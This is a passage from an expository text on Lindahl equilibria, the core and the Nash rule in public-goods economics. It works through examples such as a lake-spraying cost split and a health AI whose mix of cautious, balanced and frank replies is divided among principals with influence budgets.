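In the lake example, suppose that 1,000 households have Cat's preferences, so that none has any use for more than 24 tanks a week. They would buy 23.96 tanks for about $958, and the Lindahl payment is 96 cents each. The core still contains an outcome in which two households pay $280 each and the other 998 pay 40 cents each. The two value the spray at $288 each, so together they gain $16, the most they could gain on their own. But the total bill is always below $960, so fewer than 96 households can pay $10 or more, even in a town of a million households. Conley's convergence therefore protects the typical person well, but not the few who are charged far more.

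Conley's second condition, *strict nonsatiation*, is nearly the opposite: however much of the public good there is, the amount of private consumption a person would give up for one more unit never falls below some positive number. Once the population is large enough, nearly everyone must put nearly all of their money into the public good. Conley thinks this might describe members of utopian communities but not most consumers.

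In the first case people keep almost all of their money, and in the second almost none, so either way there is little left to bargain over. The model with n people meets neither condition. A person in the model would always give up half of her private consumption to avoid losing half of the public good, however large the amount, so she never becomes satiated. But the value to her of one more unit of the public good is x/g, which goes to zero as g grows.

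It is harder to say how often the core converges. Conley expects preferences for many public goods to satisfy asymptotic satiation. In a companion paper, however, he shows that his two conditions *generically* fail, meaning that they fail for almost all of the preferences the model allows, and that the core then generically does not converge. That paper uses a more restricted model with one public good, one private good and utility that people can transfer to each other. The two claims are compatible, since real preferences may well lie in the small set for which the core converges. Whether they do is an empirical question that one would have to settle separately for each good.

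### Changing what a coalition can do

Other economists have recovered a link to Lindahl outcomes by changing the definition of an objection or the model of what people care about.

Florenzano and del Mercato measure the public good relative to the number of people who share it. In their replica economy, a person in the full population values the total amount divided by n, while a person in a coalition values the coalition's amount divided by the number of members of her own type. They justify this on the grounds that many public goods get crowded. With this definition the core shrinks as n grows, and the outcomes that stay in the core for every n are Lindahl outcomes.

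Their definition also works on the health example. With four copies of each principal, each copy has a budget of 1/12. The starting mix has 4/9 Cautious replies, which gives principals 1 and 2 a utility of 7/9 and principal 3 a utility of 1/3. Suppose three copies of principal 1, three of principal 2 and all four of principal 3 form a coalition with a budget of 10/12, or about 0.83, and propose 0.23 Cautious and 0.60 Balanced.

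Principal 3's copies are all present, so each gets 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36, more than before. Each copy of principals 1 and 2 would normally get 0.23 + 0.36 = 0.59. But only three of the four copies are there to share the replies, so under the definition each gets 4/3 of this, or 0.79. All ten members are better off, so the coalition has an objection. These ten members can object in the same way to every mix with more than 1/6 Cautious. Mixes with less were already outside the core, so only the Lindahl mix remains in the core.

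The result depends entirely on that factor of 4/3, which makes sense for a park but not for a trained behavior. A model's refusal to help with a weapon does not protect a person better when fewer people share it. Allouch likewise describes such replica economies as artificial and says they bypass the difficulty.

In *Characterizations of equilibrium allocations in an economy with public goods*, Bhowmik (2025) has a coalition pay only a set share of the cost of any project it proposes. Foley's definition is the special case where that share is always the whole cost. Bhowmik also lets people join a coalition with only part of what they own, which has a similar effect to copying them. He proves that the outcomes to which no coalition objects are then the *cost share equilibria*, which are like ratio equilibria except that a person's share may vary from project to project.

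In the model with 10 people, suppose the rule charges everybody a tenth of the cost of any project. Person 1, who keeps 0.05 in the unequal outcome, can now object alone, since she can have the 5 units for 0.5 and raise her utility from 0.25 to 2.5. Only the Lindahl outcome survives this test, but that result depends on the equal shares, which somebody had to set first. Bhowmik reports an earlier result by Andreu Mas-Colell that if there is one private good and personal charges can instead vary freely from project to project without being negative, the equilibria make up the whole of Foley's core, including its unequal outcomes.

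Allouch changes the preferences instead. In his model people enjoy giving itself, which economists call *warm glow*. His main assumption is that once others give more than a certain amount, a person doesn't care whether they give more. He takes the idea from James Andreoni, who observed that someone who gives $100 to a charity that collects millions can hardly be doing it for the measurable effect. Each person's own giving is then much like a private good, and Allouch proves that the core eventually shrinks as copies are added.

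The outcomes that remain are what Allouch calls warm glow equilibria, in which each person has one personal price for her own giving and another for what others give. If people cared only about the total, these would be ordinary Lindahl equilibria. Allouch's theorem does not cover that case because it assumes that a person always benefits from giving more herself. Someone who cared only about the total would stop benefiting from her own giving once she stopped benefiting from that of others.

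### Which condition an AI's behavior might meet

Asymptotic satiation is the most plausible of these conditions, but only where people pay for an amount of something. Suppose many companies rely on one model and pool money to test it for dangerous failures. If the first thousand tests find most of the faults and the next thousand find few, the value of doubling the testing goes toward zero as the fund grows. In a large pool, most companies would pay close to their Lindahl contribution, although a few could still pay most of the total, as on the lake. If new uses of the model keep creating new dangers, doubling the testing may stay valuable, and the core could remain wide. Strict nonsatiation would require companies to spend nearly everything they have on testing. Warm glow fits better than it may seem, because a company may want credit for its own contribution.

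Florenzano and del Mercato's definition partly fits a group that leaves for a separate AI. Running a model costs more when more people use it, so a tenth of the users with a tenth of the money could afford about as many replies per person as before. But training the model does not cost less when fewer people use it, and the group would lose the others' contributions to that cost.

Neither of Conley's theorems applies when the principals divide a fixed total, because they have no private good to keep and the total doesn't grow when more principals arrive. The core would not shrink even if the principals were satisfied with a small share of their favorite behavior, because the argument about copying holds for any utility function.

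## Dividing a fixed total: the Nash rule and how to compute it

Copying the principals doesn't shrink the core of the health example, so a developer with millions of users could still choose any mix between 1/6 and 4/9 Cautious replies. Earlier, we found the Lindahl mix in that range by guessing which behaviors it would contain and then solving for the prices. A more direct method doesn't use prices.

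### The mix with the largest product of utilities

The *Nash rule* chooses the mix x that makes this product as large as possible:

u₁(x)^B₁ × u₂(x)^B₂ × …

The exponents are the influence budgets, so a principal with a larger budget counts for more. The rule comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Fain and colleagues proved in 2016 that if utilities are linear, budgets are equal and no behavior has a cap, the Nash rule and Lindahl equilibrium choose the same mixes. Kroer and Peters write out the proof for unequal budgets.

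The three principals in the health example have equal budgets, so we can simply multiply their utilities together. For a mix with a share c of Cautious replies and the rest Balanced, the product is

(0.6 + 0.4c)² × 0.6(1 − c)

Its slope is zero when 0.8/(0.6 + 0.4c) = 1/(1 − c), which gives c = 1/6. This is the Lindahl mix. Including Frank replies would not raise the product. We have already ruled out as wasteful any mix that contains both Cautious and Frank, and the product never exceeds 0.216 for a mix of only Balanced and Frank.

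| Mix | Product of the three utilities |
|---|---|
| Cautious only | 0 |
| 2/3 Cautious, 1/3 Frank | 0.148 |
| 4/9 Cautious, 5/9 Balanced | 0.202 |
| Balanced only | 0.216 |
| 1/6 Cautious, 5/6 Balanced | 0.222 |

When one principal's utility changes and the others' stay fixed, the product changes by the same percentage. Raising principal 3's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, and so does raising it from 0.3 to 0.6. If anyone's utility is 0, the product is 0, so the rule never leaves a principal with nothing.

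Rescaling one principal's values doesn't change the chosen mix, because it multiplies the product by the same number for every mix.

Adding a constant to a principal's values does change the result, as it did when we changed the default, so each principal's values must be measured from the default here too.

### Where the Lindahl prices come from

The logarithm of the product is largest at the same mix as the product itself, and it is easier to work with:

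B₁ log u₁(x) + B₂ log u₂(x) + …

If we add a small amount of behavior j, principal i's utility rises by vᵢⱼ per unit and its logarithm by vᵢⱼ/uᵢ. The whole sum therefore rises, per unit of behavior j, by

Pⱼ = B₁v₁ⱼ/u₁ + B₂v₂ⱼ/u₂ + …

Each term is the formula for one principal's Lindahl price, so Pⱼ is the total price of a unit of behavior j across all the principals.

When the product is as large as possible, replacing some of one behavior with an equal amount of another cannot raise the sum of logarithms. All behaviors in the mix must therefore have the same Pⱼ, and no behavior outside it can have a higher one.

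We can find the common value by multiplying each Pⱼ by the share xⱼ and adding the results. Principal i's part of this sum is Bᵢ × (vᵢ₁x₁ + vᵢ₂x₂ + …)/uᵢ, which equals Bᵢ, and the budgets add up to 1, so the sum is 1. The shares also add up to 1, so the common value is 1. This is the profit-maximization condition of a Lindahl equilibrium. The other two conditions also hold, because at these prices every behavior gives a principal the same value per unit of budget, and the mix costs that principal exactly Bᵢ.

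Conversely, any mix that meets these conditions has the largest product, because the sum of logarithms is concave and so has no lower peaks. In the health example, the prices add up to 1 for Cautious, 1 for Balanced and 2/3 for Frank, as we found earlier.

There can be more than one Lindahl mix, for example if everyone values two behaviors identically, but *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* states that all of them give each principal the same utility. The same theorem gives a third description of these mixes, *proportional fairness*, which Frank Kelly introduced in 1997 for sharing the capacity of a network. To compare the current mix with an alternative, we divide each principal's utility under the alternative by its current utility. The current mix is proportionally fair if the average of these ratios, weighted by budget, is at most 1 for every alternative. If the health AI switched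 from the Lindahl mix to Cautious replies only, the ratios would be 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and their average would be 1.

This equivalence fails when every option is a burden. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (Tao and Zheng, 2025) defines a Lindahl equilibrium for this case and shows that, for a broad class of preferences, the equilibria are the stationary points of the product of the burdens, which need not be its highest or lowest points.

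### When utility is not linear

Fain and colleagues give a simple case in which the Nash rule is far from the core. Suppose two groups of equal size each like only one behavior. The first group's utility equals the share of its behavior, and the second group's equals the square root of its share. The Nash rule then gives the first group 2/3 of the mix and the second group 1/3. Either group could get a share of 1/2 with its own budget, so the second group has an objection.

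Taking the square root of a group's utility doesn't change which mixes the group prefers, so the core stays the same, but the Nash rule also depends on how quickly utility rises. The Lindahl outcome gives each group half. For cases like this one, Fain and colleagues found a different function to maximize, which as far as they knew gave the first efficient way to compute a Lindahl equilibrium.

The Nash rule still gives a Lindahl equilibrium if doubling every amount doubles everyone's utility. Tao and Zheng prove this for all concave utilities of this kind; earlier proofs covered only special cases. For other concave utilities, they show that a Lindahl equilibrium always reaches at least 69% of the largest possible Nash product, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

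### Proportional response

Even a small problem may not have an answer as tidy as the health example's. In an example from Kroer and Peters, four people with equal budgets choose among three projects. The first person likes only project 1, the second likes 1 and 3, the third likes 1 and 2, and the fourth likes 2 and 3. Projects 2 and 3 each get (7 − √17)/16 of the total, or about 18%. No fraction equals this number exactly, so a computer has to approximate it.

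One way to do this is *proportional response*. Each principal starts by dividing its budget equally among the behaviors it values. The following steps then repeat:

1. Add up the contributions to each behavior. The totals are the current mix.
2. For each principal, work out how much of its utility comes from each behavior in that mix.
3. Each principal divides its budget again, in the same proportions as its utility.

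In the health example, principals 1 and 2 each start by putting 1/6 on Cautious and 1/6 on Balanced, and principal 3 starts by putting 1/6 on Balanced and 1/6 on Frank. The first mix is therefore 1/3 Cautious, 1/2 Balanced and 1/6 Frank.

From this mix, principal 1 gets 0.333 of its utility from Cautious and 0.3 from Balanced. It therefore shifts its budget to 53% on Cautious and 47% on Balanced, and principal 2 does the same. Principal 3 gets 0.3 from Balanced and 0.167 from Frank, so it puts 64% of its budget on Balanced. It raises this to 73% in the second round and 79% in the third.

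| | Cautious | Balanced | Frank | Utility of principals 1 and 2 | Utility of principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| After 1 round | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| After 50 rounds | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

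Principal 3's utility falls at first, because it moves its budget away from Frank before Balanced has grown enough to compensate. The product of the three utilities still rises at every step in the table.

Each round multiplies a behavior's share by Pⱼ, the sum of the principals' current Lindahl prices for it. The share grows if Pⱼ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The shares stop changing when Pⱼ is 1 for every behavior with a positive share.

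However, a behavior with a share of zero stays at zero, because the method updates each share by multiplying it. If the AI started with 2/3 Cautious replies, 1/3 Frank replies and no Balanced ones, the mix would never change, although all three principals would prefer to include Balanced. A developer who uses this method should therefore start with some of every behavior.

### How fast it converges

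Thomas Cover found the same process in 1984 while studying how an investor should divide money among stocks. He showed that it converges, but for almost 40 years nobody had a bound on its speed. Renbo Zhao in 2023, and Kroer and Peters independently, proved that with m behaviors and a total of 1, the logarithm of the Nash product is within log(m)/t of its maximum after t rounds. (This is the natural logarithm.)

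For the health example, log(3)/10 is about 0.11, so after ten rounds the weighted product must be at least about 90% of its maximum. It is actually above 99%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of principals, so it doesn't weaken when an AI has many users.

The guarantee about objections is weaker. With n equal budgets, Kroer and Peters's results imply that after t rounds no coalition can raise every member's utility by more than a fraction 8n√(log(m)/t), once t is large enough. For three principals, this bound falls below 10% only after about 63,000 rounds. But after ten rounds of the health example, no coalition could give all its members even 2% more. A round takes a computer almost no time for three principals, but the worst-case guarantee requires many more rounds as n grows.

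Kroer and Peters also explain that the process works so well because it is the same as *mirror descent*, a standard method that improves its objective in steps, keeping each new point close to the previous one. Tao and Zheng reach the same rate by showing that the problem has the same solution as a market for private goods in which each buyer wants the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The prices in that market are the shares in the Lindahl mix. This lets them apply results from private markets and extend proportional response to many nonlinear utilities.

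### Asking people for a direction

These calculations need everyone's values as numbers, which most people would struggle to provide. Fain and colleagues suggest that the developer instead show a randomly chosen person the current mix and let her move it a small, fixed distance in any direction. Her choice shows how much she values each behavior relative to the others, which is enough to calculate how the mix should change on her account. The method rescales her choice before changing the mix, so the next mix is not the one she picked. Over many people, these changes move the mix toward the one with the largest Nash product, as long as people answer honestly.

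Charging everyone the same price would also be simpler, but it would be a poor substitute for personal prices. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (Garg, Goel and Plaut, 2018) studies a list of yes-or-no issues, where each person gets the same amount of artificial currency and buys probability for the side she prefers on each issue. With one price per issue, the Nash product can fall short of the best possible by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people. If each pair of people who disagree on an issue has its own price instead, the market reaches the largest Nash product. An AI's behavior includes many issues of this kind, such as whether to ask a clarifying question before answering.

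### Why caps break the Nash rule

With caps, the Nash rule can choose a mix outside the core. Kroer and Peters show this with three people who each direct 2 units of a total of 6:

| | Budget | Project A | Project B | Project C | Project D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cap | | 3 | none | none | none |

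The Nash rule puts 3 units into A and 3 into D, so everyone has a utility of 3 and the product is 27. But persons 1 and 2 have 4 units between them. They could put 3 into A and half a unit into each of B and C, which would give them a utility of 3.5 each. They therefore have an objection, and the outcome is not even in the weak core.

In a Lindahl equilibrium, persons 1 and 2 can split the cost of A equally, paying 1.5 each. Each then spends the remaining half unit on a project that only that person likes, and person 3 spends 2 units on D. The utilities are 3.5, 3.5 and 2, with a product of 24.5. The Nash rule selects the other outcome because an extra unit of D raises person 3's utility by a larger percentage. It gives D 3 units, although only person 3 likes D and person 3's budget is 2. Persons 1 and 2 lose part of their influence because they agree about A.

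Kroer and Peters cite a proof by Kamesh Munagala and colleagues that the Nash outcome, even when it falls outside the core, stays within a factor of two of it.

### Kroer and Peters's program

When Fain and colleagues published their paper in 2016, they asked whether anyone could compute a Lindahl equilibrium efficiently when goods have caps. Foley's existence proof provides no method for this. Kroer and Peters's answer, which the *Journal of the ACM* accepted in 2026, is to keep track of who pays for what. Instead of searching over mixes, their program searches over contributions. It maximizes

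the sum of bᵢⱼ log vᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ log(bᵢⱼ/xⱼ)

over all principals i and the behaviors j that they value, where xⱼ is the total contribution to behavior j.

The first term is larger when principals contribute to behaviors they value highly. In the second, bᵢⱼ/xⱼ is the fraction of behavior j that principal i funds, which is its Lindahl price pᵢⱼ. The logarithm of a fraction is negative, so subtracting it adds to the total. It adds more when the fraction is small, so the second term favors behaviors that others also fund. Together, the two terms are bᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ), so each unit of budget that principal i contributes to behavior j adds log(vᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ) to the total.

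In the health example, if every principal puts its whole budget on its favorite behavior, principals 1 and 2 share the cost of Cautious and get a value of 2 per unit of price, while principal 3 pays for Frank alone and gets 1. The program's total is (2 log 2 + log 1)/3, or 0.46. In the Lindahl equilibrium, principals 1 and 2 still get 2, but principal 3 gets 1.5 from Balanced, and the total rises to 0.60.

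The program has two constraints. No principal may contribute more than its budget, and the total contributions to a behavior may not exceed its cap. Under the first constraint, project D in the example above can't receive more than person 3's 2 units. The Nash rule uses budgets only as weights, so adding caps to it doesn't protect anyone's budget in this way.

Kroer and Peters prove that any solution of their program is a Lindahl equilibrium in which nobody pays for a behavior they don't value. Their proof is also the first to show that an equilibrium exists with caps without relying on a fixed-point theorem. Before solving the program, one has to rescale all positive values to be above 1, or the solution may leave budgets unspent. Rescaling doesn't affect which outcomes are Lindahl equilibria, but it can affect which equilibrium the program selects if the caps are so tight that some principals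 can't spend their budgets.

The exact answer may be irrational, so a computer can only approximate it. Kroer and Peters show that the computing time grows moderately with the size of the problem and the number of correct digits. Their approximate equilibrium may slightly overspend the total, and they don't claim that their definition is the most natural one. But no coalition can make all its members better off by more than a small amount. Other researchers already use the result, for example in *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (2025).

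With caps, several Lindahl equilibria can exist that give people different utilities. Suppose two people with budgets of 1 both like a project with a cap of 1, and each also likes a private project. The shared project gets its full unit, but the equilibrium conditions allow any division of the other unit. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) has an example with the most lopsided outcome, in which the second person pays for the whole shared project and the first spends everything on their private project. Kroer and Peters's program instead divides the cost of the shared project equally and gives each private project half a unit. They suggest the program may be a good rule for choosing among equilibria.

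### Tests on city budgets

Fain and colleagues tested an earlier method on votes from seven participatory budgeting elections, which had between 200 and 3,000 voters and at most 30 projects. They assumed that a voter's utility from a project rises until the project is fully funded, which has the same effect as a cap. Their method adjusted one project at a time and sometimes cycled, but it converged on all seven elections after they added a little random noise to the votes.

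They then compared the result with the plan that maximizes total utility. In Boston, about 2,000 people had voted on ten projects with a budget of $1 million. Both plans fully funded free Wi-Fi, water bottle stations, bike-share stations and a road repair. The core solution also covered 31% of the cost of a dance studio, which the total-utility plan didn't fund. When the researchers rounded the results to whole projects, the two methods chose the same ones in Boston, as they did in almost all of the seven elections.

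Fain and colleagues suggest that voters' preferences may have been roughly independent. The two methods would differ much more if a sizable minority consistently wanted different things from the majority. Disagreements about AI may well be like this, for instance if they follow political or religious lines. The Boston result is therefore weak evidence that a developer could simply maximize total utility.

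Kroer and Peters ran their program on Pabulib, a public collection of participatory budgeting votes. The slowest case, a Warsaw election with 14,897 voters and 134 projects, took 822 seconds to solve and about 25 minutes including setup. A shared AI could have far more users, but people with the same values can count as one principal with a combined budget, so the amount of computation depends on the number of different sets of values. The Warsaw election had 11,426 different sets. Asking people to rate a few behaviors on a short scale would produce far fewer.

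### What a cap could mean for an AI

A developer may want to limit a behavior for its own reasons, and a cap that looks neutral can shift influence between principals. For example, the health AI's developer might allow Balanced replies in at most half of all conversations because they take the most computing time, or limit Cautious replies to a tenth because it worries about sending too many people to a doctor.

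| | Cautious | Balanced | Frank | Utility of principals 1 and 2 | Utility of principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Balanced at most 1/2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Cautious at most 1/10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The figures for the first cap come from Kroer and Peters's program. When Balanced replies are limited, principal 3 loses almost a quarter of its utility, while principals 1 and 2 gain. Balanced was the only behavior that others would help principal 3 fund, and principal 3 now has to spend part of its budget on Frank replies that nobody else wants. The cap also makes the outcome less definite, since every mix with half Balanced and between 3% and 13% Frank replies is now a Lindahl equilibrium. The Nash rule's choice, with about 7% Frank, is one of them, so caps don't always take the Nash rule out of the core.

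A cap can also represent a principal's preferences. If a developer divides training effort among several faults in a model, a principal may see no benefit in more work on a fault once the developer has fixed it. Kroer and Peters point out that a cap is equivalent to a utility that stops rising at the cap. They extend the idea to utilities whose rate of increase falls in steps. For example, a principal might value warnings fully in the first 20% of replies and half as much after that. The program can treat the first 20% and the rest as two behaviors, with a cap of 20% on the first. The resulting mix is in the core, but Kroer and Peters don't know whether it is a Lindahl equilibrium for the original utilities.

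The program doesn't yet cover some limits. For example, requiring at least a fifth of the replies to be Cautious amounts to capping all other behaviors together at 80%, and Kroer and Peters leave open whether the method can handle a cap on a group of behaviors.

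## Reasons to prefer the Lindahl outcome to others in the core

The Nash rule leads to the Lindahl mix when there are no caps, but other mixes in the core are equally immune to objections. In the health example, mixes in the core have between 1/6 and 4/9 Cautious replies, and the choice among them determines whether principal 3's utility is 1/2 or 1/3. Economists have given several reasons for choosing the Lindahl outcome, and some have proposed other ways to choose.

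### Agreement at prices chosen to produce it

The most familiar reason to prefer the Lindahl outcome is that everyone wants the same outcome at their own prices. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) add in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash* that these prices reflect how much each person benefits, which makes them look like a fair way to share a burden.

However, the people involved did not negotiate these prices. Delacretaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025), in *Public goods, social alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG relationship*, describe them as set by a fictitious auctioneer who knows everyone's values and all the costs. If a baker charges too much for bread, customers go to another baker. But only Amy faces her price for spray, so no competition pushes it toward $14.

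An auctioneer with the same knowledge could also get everyone to agree on other outcomes. Suppose Amy pays $16 a tank for the first five tanks and $14 for each after that, while Eve pays nothing for the first five and then $2 a tank. Bev, Cat and Dee pay their Lindahl prices. The payments still total $40 a tank, and all five women still want 16 tanks, because the last tank costs each exactly what it is worth to her. But Amy now pays $234 a week instead of $224, and Eve pays $22 instead of $32. No group has an objection to this outcome either.

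This is a cost share equilibrium, in which a person's share can vary with the amount. Mas-Colell showed that these equilibria make up the whole core when there is one private good. *An Equivalence Result for the Core of an Economy* (Weber and Wiesmeth, 1990) refined his result for an economy with one public good, where the Lindahl outcomes correspond to the equilibria in which each person pays a constant share of the cost. According to *The Pure Theory of Public Goods*, cost share equilibria are still in the core when there are several private goods, but no longer make up all of it.

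In the one-good model, people can agree on any core outcome if they face the right payments. The Lindahl outcome differs only in that each person pays a constant price per unit. A constant price is simpler to state but not obviously fairer. Bhowmik lets cost shares vary with each person's benefits from a project and treats them as voluntary contributions rather than a fixed tax.

For a shared AI, we can get the same kind of agreement by changing the influence budgets. At the Lindahl prices for the health example, all three principals would want 4/9 Cautious and 5/9 Balanced replies if principals 1 and 2 had budgets of 7/18 each and principal 3 had 2/9. They would agree on Cautious replies alone if principal 3's budget were 0, because any other mix would exceed that budget. So agreement at personal prices supports an outcome only to the extent that the budgets are justified.

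### Reaching the Lindahl outcome by bargaining

The agreement would mean more if people could reach it without an auctioneer. *A Network Approach to Public Goods* (Elliott and Golub, 2019) describes a game in which they can. The players take turns proposing ratios, such as "for every unit I contribute, you contribute three". Everyone then either vetoes the proposal or states the most they are willing to contribute. If nobody vetoes, they make the largest contributions that fit both the ratios and everyone's limits. If someone does, the next player proposes after a delay, which everyone wants to avoid.

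On the lake, someone could propose that for every $2 from Eve, Dee pays $5, Cat $8, Bev $11 and Amy $14. At these ratios, all five would set limits that lead to 16 tanks. If someone instead proposed equal payments, Eve's limit would stop the group at 10 tanks, and the group would gain $550 a week rather than $640. Elliott and Golub show that in every efficient equilibrium of the game, the players immediately agree on a Lindahl outcome. The game can also have inefficient equilibria, so the result depends on the players avoiding them.

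They also consider a designer who can write any rules for the negotiation but doesn't know the players' preferences. The designer wants every equilibrium to be efficient and to leave nobody worse off than before, and doesn't want small changes in preferences to force large changes in the result. With at least three players, the Lindahl outcomes are exactly those that are equilibria under every set of rules that meets these conditions, though some sets of rules may have other equilibria too. A designer who wants as few equilibrium outcomes as possible therefore has a reason to aim for the Lindahl outcome.

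This is a better argument than agreement at given prices, but it makes the demanding assumptions that the players can commit to their contributions and know each other's preferences. A few companies that pool money for safety testing could sign a contract and might know each other fairly well, but millions of users of one AI can do neither.

### Checking an outcome by asking about small changes

Lindahl outcomes can also be easier to check. In Elliott and Golub's model, each person chooses how much to contribute, and contributing more hurts her but helps the others. They prove that an outcome with positive contributions is a Lindahl outcome exactly when changing everyone's contributions by the same small percentage leaves everyone as well off as before.

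If the five homeowners raise their Lindahl payments by 1%, they can buy 16.16 tanks instead of 16. Amy pays $2.24 more, and the extra 0.16 tanks are worth $2.24 to her at $14 each. Eve pays 32 cents more and gets a benefit worth 32 cents. For each of the other three, the extra benefit also equals the extra payment.

In *Testing Core Membership in Public Goods Economies*, Bodwin (2017) uses this result to prove that Lindahl outcomes are exactly the outcomes we can certify to be in the core using only *local information*, meaning people's utilities at the outcome and how they respond to small changes around it. He assumes that utility is smooth and concave, so the marginal value of contributions never rises as contributions grow, and that no one's contribution harms anyone else.

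To see why local information is enough at a Lindahl outcome, suppose a coalition has an objection z, in which people outside the coalition contribute nothing.

1. For each member, divide her contribution in z by her Lindahl contribution. Choose the member for whom this fraction is largest, and call the fraction t.
2. Multiply everyone's Lindahl contribution by t. The chosen member now contributes the same as in z, and everyone else contributes at least as much as in z. She is therefore at least as well off as in z.
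3. A small proportional change at the Lindahl outcome doesn't affect her utility. Because utility is concave, a large proportional change can't raise it.
4. She is therefore at least as well off at the Lindahl outcome as in z, so she would not join the objection.

At other core outcomes, local information about how people respond to small changes is not enough to show that everyone is better off than if they paid nothing. When Amy pays $234 and Eve pays $22 for 16 tanks, a 1% increase costs Amy $2.34 and gives her a benefit of only $2.24, so she would rather everyone paid a little less. Her response would be the same if every tank were worth $14 to her, in which case all 16 would be worth $224 and she would be better off paying nothing. In fact, the earlier tanks are worth more, and the spray is worth $352 to her in total.

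This is a practical advantage, since people can probably judge a small change to what they have better than a plan for leaving with some of their neighbors. It also avoids checking every coalition, and 30 people can form more than a billion of them. Bodwin's method for testing any outcome reduces this second advantage, though. It removes one person at a time from the possible objectors, and the number of optimization problems it solves grows only in proportion to the number of people.

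Local certification doesn't single out the Lindahl mix in the fixed-total model. If utilities are concave, any plan that a principal prefers to the current mix is also better for that principal under a linear approximation of its utility at that mix. So if no coalition has an objection under the linear approximations, none has one under the real utilities. In the health example, this certifies every mix from 1/6 to 4/9 Cautious. Amy's example differs because she can keep any money she doesn't contribute, whereas a principal has no other use for its influence budget.

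### Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms

A different approach is to list properties that a fair choice should have and see which outcomes satisfy them. Gul and Pesendorfer do this for bargaining problems. In their setting, a problem is the set of utilities that a group can reach, together with the lowest utility for each person, called the disagreement point. One problem *dominates* another if each outcome of the second has a counterpart in the first that is at least as good for everyone, and each outcome of the first has a counterpart in the second that is at least as bad for everyone. They require a rule to satisfy four axioms:

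- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of someone's utility doesn't change which outcomes the rule selects.
- Symmetry: if people are dividing a fixed amount of utility, each gets an equal share.
- Consistency: if the rule selects an outcome in one problem, and that outcome is also available in a problem that the first one dominates, the rule selects it there too.
- Justifiability: the rule may select an outcome only if it is the sole choice in some dominating problem.

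In their example, Ann and Bob divide a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Ann can argue that the peanut butter cake is of no use to Bob, so they should set it aside for her and split the chocolate cake. If her utility from both cakes together is 1, and Bob's from the chocolate cake is 1, this gives her a utility of 3/4 and him 1/2. Bob can reply that if he had no allergy, they would each get one cake, so he should get all the chocolate cake. That gives her 1/2 and him 1. Both divisions are justifiable, and so is every division in between.

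Gul and Pesendorfer prove that only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and that it selects exactly the outcomes allowed by their looser Lindahl definition. The axioms therefore support the whole range from 1/6 to 4/9 Cautious in the health example and give no reason to choose one end over the other.

We can get a single outcome by changing the axioms to compare only problems with the same disagreement point. If a rule selects one outcome and satisfies scale invariance, symmetry and either of the other two axioms in this narrower form, it must be Nash's bargaining solution. This is the Nash rule with equal budgets, so it gives Bob the whole chocolate cake and the health AI its Lindahl mix.

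Gul and Pesendorfer also show that each of their equilibria is a Nash outcome measured from some other starting point. If we measure the utilities of principals 1 and 2 from c instead of 0, the Nash rule gives a Cautious share of (1 + 5c)/6. Raising c from 0 to 1/3 moves the mix from one end of the range to the other. Ann's argument also uses a different starting point, because she measures her gains from already having the peanut butter cake. Under the axioms, then, the choice within the core depends on the default. If the three principals would have no AI without an agreement, there is a good case for starting everyone at 0, and so for the Lindahl mix.

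In *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2025), a revised version of the paper, Gul and Pesendorfer call these outcomes pseudo Lindahl equilibria and give people different welfare weights, which could represent unequal influence budgets.

### The Shapley value and symmetric choices from the core

The *Shapley value* gives each person the average amount that she adds to the group's total gain when people join in a random order. On the lake, Eve adds nothing if she joins first, because she would not buy spray alone. If she joins last, she adds $159.50. Her average over all the orders is about $85 a week, compared with $171 for Amy. At Lindahl prices, each of them gains $128.

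| Weekly payment for 16 tanks | Lindahl | The schedule with $16 for Amy's first tanks | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | $224 | $234 | $181 |
| Bev | $176 | $176 | $154 |
| Cat | $128 | $128 | $128 |
| Dee | $80 | $80 | $101 |
| Eve | $32 | $22 | $75 |

All three sets of payments are in the core. Eve pays more than twice as much under the Shapley value as under Lindahl prices because she adds less to most groups than Amy does. But Lindahl prices depend only on what one more tank is worth to each of them when there are already 16.

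Gardner (1975), in *Shapley Value And Lindahl Equilibrium For An Economy With A Public Good*, notes that in a private-goods economy with a continuum of people, where the core and the market outcomes coincide, the Shapley value leads to the same result. This can fail with public goods. Aumann, Gardner and Rosenthal (1977), in *Core and value for a public-goods economy*, give an example with a continuum of people in which the Shapley value is outside the core. Lindahl outcomes are in the core by Foley's theorem, so they have an advantage over the Shapley value if stability comes first. The Shapley value in this form also needs a common currency for everyone's gains, which the principals of a shared AI lack.

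One could instead choose a core outcome that treats people more symmetrically, so that those who matter equally to every group gain equally. In *How to share the cost of a public good?*, Champsaur (1975) found that in a model with one private and one public good, Lindahl outcomes lack some of the core's symmetry properties, and some core outcomes are more symmetric.

In the lake example, suppose that Amy has only one neighbor, Fay, who values every tank at $20 however many they buy. Neither would buy a $40 tank alone, but together they can gain $50 by buying 10 tanks, so each is equally necessary. Fay's Lindahl price must be $20, because at a lower price she would want an unlimited amount and at a higher price none. She therefore pays $200 for spray worth $200 to her and gains nothing, while Amy gains the whole $50. A symmetric choice would have Amy pay $225 and Fay $175, so that each gains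 $25.

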